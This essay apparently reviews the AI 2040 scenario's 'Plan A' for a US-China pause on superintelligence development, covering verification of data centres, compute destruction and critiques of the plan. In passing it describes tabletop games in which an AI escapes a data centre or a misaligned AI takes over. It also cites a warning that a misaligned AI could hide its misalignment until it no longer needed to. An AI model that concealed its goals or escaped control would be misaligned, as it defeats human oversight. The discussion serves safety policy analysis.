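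The test's result also depends on which story is used. In another of the group's examples, OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes developers pay for any harm does little here, because the company must either risk losing control of the AI or give up its lead. The same law might work well in a story about criminals misusing a chatbot. The AI Futures Project accepts this and wants people to argue openly about which story is more plausible. It also says that a plan must do more than pass the test to deserve support.

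### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present their plan as the least bad one they know. They assume that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, that no company would have much of a lead, and that none would slow down alone. The scenario mixes recommendation and prediction. They recommend that governments adopt the plan but do not expect this to happen, and they predict what would follow if it did. For instance, they recommend an income for citizens who lose their jobs to AI, while the smaller payments to foreigners in the story are a prediction of what politicians would agree to.

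| Date | Events in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and stop new training runs for about six months while they set up verification |
| Early 2030s | Development resumes cautiously and in public; the world economy grows by about 85% in a year |
| Mid- to late 2030s | Countries pause again at AI that matches top experts in nearly all mental work; 8% of Americans have paid jobs |
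| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, after researchers have solved alignment |

The deal has four principles. The first is to buy time by forbidding an intelligence explosion. The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish their training methods and the activity in their research data centres but keep customers' conversations private. The third, which should follow from the first two, is that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and no single company holds overwhelming power. The fourth is that progress should be reversible if the deal collapses.

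To verify the deal, both countries would declare their large data centres and admit inspectors. Kokotajlo estimates that these centres hold about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI research. Existing centres would be fitted with equipment that allows them to serve customers but not train large models. New centres would publish logs of their research as it happened, because a company could cheat between monthly audits. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later costs would be 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

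A government might still hide a project. The group considered a case in which China runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that it would be too small to overtake the open projects for at least a couple of years. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the large data centres could do it in months, so a world without a deal would be even more dangerous. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal safer, because a hidden project that fast would defeat the deal too.

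For reversibility, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's new data centres. For example, the chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. Since someone might hack such a switch, the plan also suggests that the United States build its new centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's centres without firing missiles at its rival's home territory. Kokotajlo says other countries could host the centres if Mongolia or Canada refused.

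The scenario also compares Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Under Plan S, countries shut down AI development. Kokotajlo's choice among the plans depends on how long he thinks a deal could last. He would lean towards S if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades, but would want something faster than Plan A if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat.

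### If the deal breaks down

The group thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe, especially in the first years. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and both countries start racing again.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan could make that second race much worse. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets total compute grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and some 15 hours in 2040.

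Destroying new data centres is supposed to prevent this, but nearly all of the new compute would have to be destroyed. If a tenth of it survived in 2033, the world would still have about 11 times as much compute as when the deal began, and the explosion would be roughly five times as fast. Hidden chips also matter more over time, because 1 per cent of all compute in 2033 would equal all the compute that existed in 2030.

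Kokotajlo replies that a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal would have, since researchers would have had extra years to study alignment and more people would be prepared. That is plausible if the destruction works. If it works badly, Davidson's objection seems decisive, because the extra research would help little if people had only two weeks to apply it.

Governments could also limit compute, so that there would be less to destroy. The group's tabletop games suggest that limiting compute is not enough by itself. In about two of them, players restricted compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment for several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits and a misaligned AI took over.

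### Long chains and rare cooperation

Each detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If a plan needs ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who found every step convincing would probably guess far higher. One cause is the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. The AI Futures Project lists this as a drawback of its method, and adds that writers can grow more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over.

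The 11 per cent assumes that the steps are independent. If the first has an 80 per cent chance but its success makes each of the other nine 95 per cent likely, the whole chain has a 50 per cent chance. Many details in Plan A are optional, but Kokotajlo names three essential parts that he considers unlikely: a major deal with China, companies going much slower than they could, and total research transparency. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which would require each of the three to have a chance of about 37 to 58 per cent, given the ones before it. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even under Plan A, so the chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe is about 4 to 17 per cent.

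These odds would discredit a forecast, but they matter less for a recommendation, because AI 2040 considers the alternatives worse and because some of the preparation, such as verification equipment, would help with other agreements too. The danger is that governments prepare for Plan A and neglect the more probable futures in which it never happens.

Cooperation between the US and Chinese governments is the hardest part of Plan A to believe. Before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for autumn 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI...* (2026) was more hopeful. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In Plan A, the United States keeps its lead in compute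 throughout. Public research would help Chinese companies catch up in methods, but China's leaders might well consider that too little.

The group has played about a hundred tabletop games, most of which begin a few months before AI research is automated. Leaders in these games often let the race continue until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then cooperated to shut everything down, usually too late. In about ten other games, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. This is weak evidence that the plan would work, but it doesn't indicate whether the plan would be adopted, because the organisers assumed the agreement, which is the most difficult step.

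Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation. For example, a law could make AI companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks may now take half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones, and that China would take an American offer more seriously if American companies had already accepted limits. This version is better than the published one because its first step doesn't need a treaty.

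### What one storyline leaves out

An outside critique from July 2026, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the open research but calls the plan only half a deal. The scenario explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and could destroy it, but barely explains how they would decide what is allowed. Suppose an American company wanted to train a model that it considered safe and China considered dangerous. The countries could argue, threaten and bargain, or one could start destroying data centres, but they would have no agreed rule for settling the dispute.

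Kokotajlo says this was deliberate. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all of them would dispute particular cases until a more formal process developed. He thinks this is more realistic than a global regulator. He may be right, but the group's method is to work out what happens next, and the plan offers least here. Agreed thresholds like those in the companies' if-then commitments would at least narrow the disputes.

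A single story also makes it easy to overlook other ways events could go. In a comment on the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader, Csaba Tóth, points out that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it has legal powers that might allow this and voters might like it. Tóth doubts that any government that believed superintelligence was near would leave it in private hands. If Tóth is right, many of the plan's measures for keeping multiple companies in competition would need rewriting.

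*Plan A* (Larsen 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, including detailed versions of other people's proposals. Larsen argues that abstract plans, which are meant to be consistent with many futures, are hard to judge because nobody has explored their trade-offs in depth in any one future. He also thinks they are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. This is a fair defence of detail, but until someone writes the rival scenarios, Plan A will look more solid than its competitors partly because nobody has examined the others as closely.

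### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask which of the resulting problems people must work on now, rather than following one storyline. They argue that even if AI improvement slowed to half its present rate, AI could still overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technology. The research effort it supplies could then grow another millionfold within ten years.

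The history of nuclear weapons gives an idea of what this would mean. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and countries signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, the test would have come about eight months after the discovery. If diplomats had still needed 23 years after the test to agree on a treaty, technology would have advanced in that time as much as it would in 230 years at the old pace.

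MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that force important decisions which are hard to reverse. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a scramble for resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. Leaving a problem until then does have advantages, since the later advisers would be much more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out three reasons why some problems cannot wait:

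- **The problem arrives first.** AI might help someone design a dangerous virus years before any superintelligence can help defend against it.
- **The chance to act ends first.** Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that is already far ahead has little reason to.
- **Early work changes the help itself.** A government that learns to use AI advice now may get superintelligent help sooner, or use it better.

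A deal between the United States and China passes the second test, because it would be much harder to reach once one side had superintelligence. However, Plan A leaves most of the alignment problem for later. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade. He hopes that a billion AIs of roughly human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years while the pause keeps them at a level people can still control.

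The first test requires forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive, and the 2022 forecasting tournament showed how badly even experts can judge which one is about to advance rapidly. The second test can justify work on almost anything, because someone can always describe an opportunity that might disappear. Acting early can also do harm. A treaty on space or a law on digital minds written in 2027 would reflect what people knew then and might be very hard to change. Early measures are easier to defend if a later government could undo them.

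Deferral also assumes that people can tell whether a superintelligence is aligned. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, in which case asking it for help could be worse than leaving the problem unsolved. People may also ignore good advice. In one of the tabletop games, AIs at several companies warned that they could not reliably align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster because they feared a rival would win.
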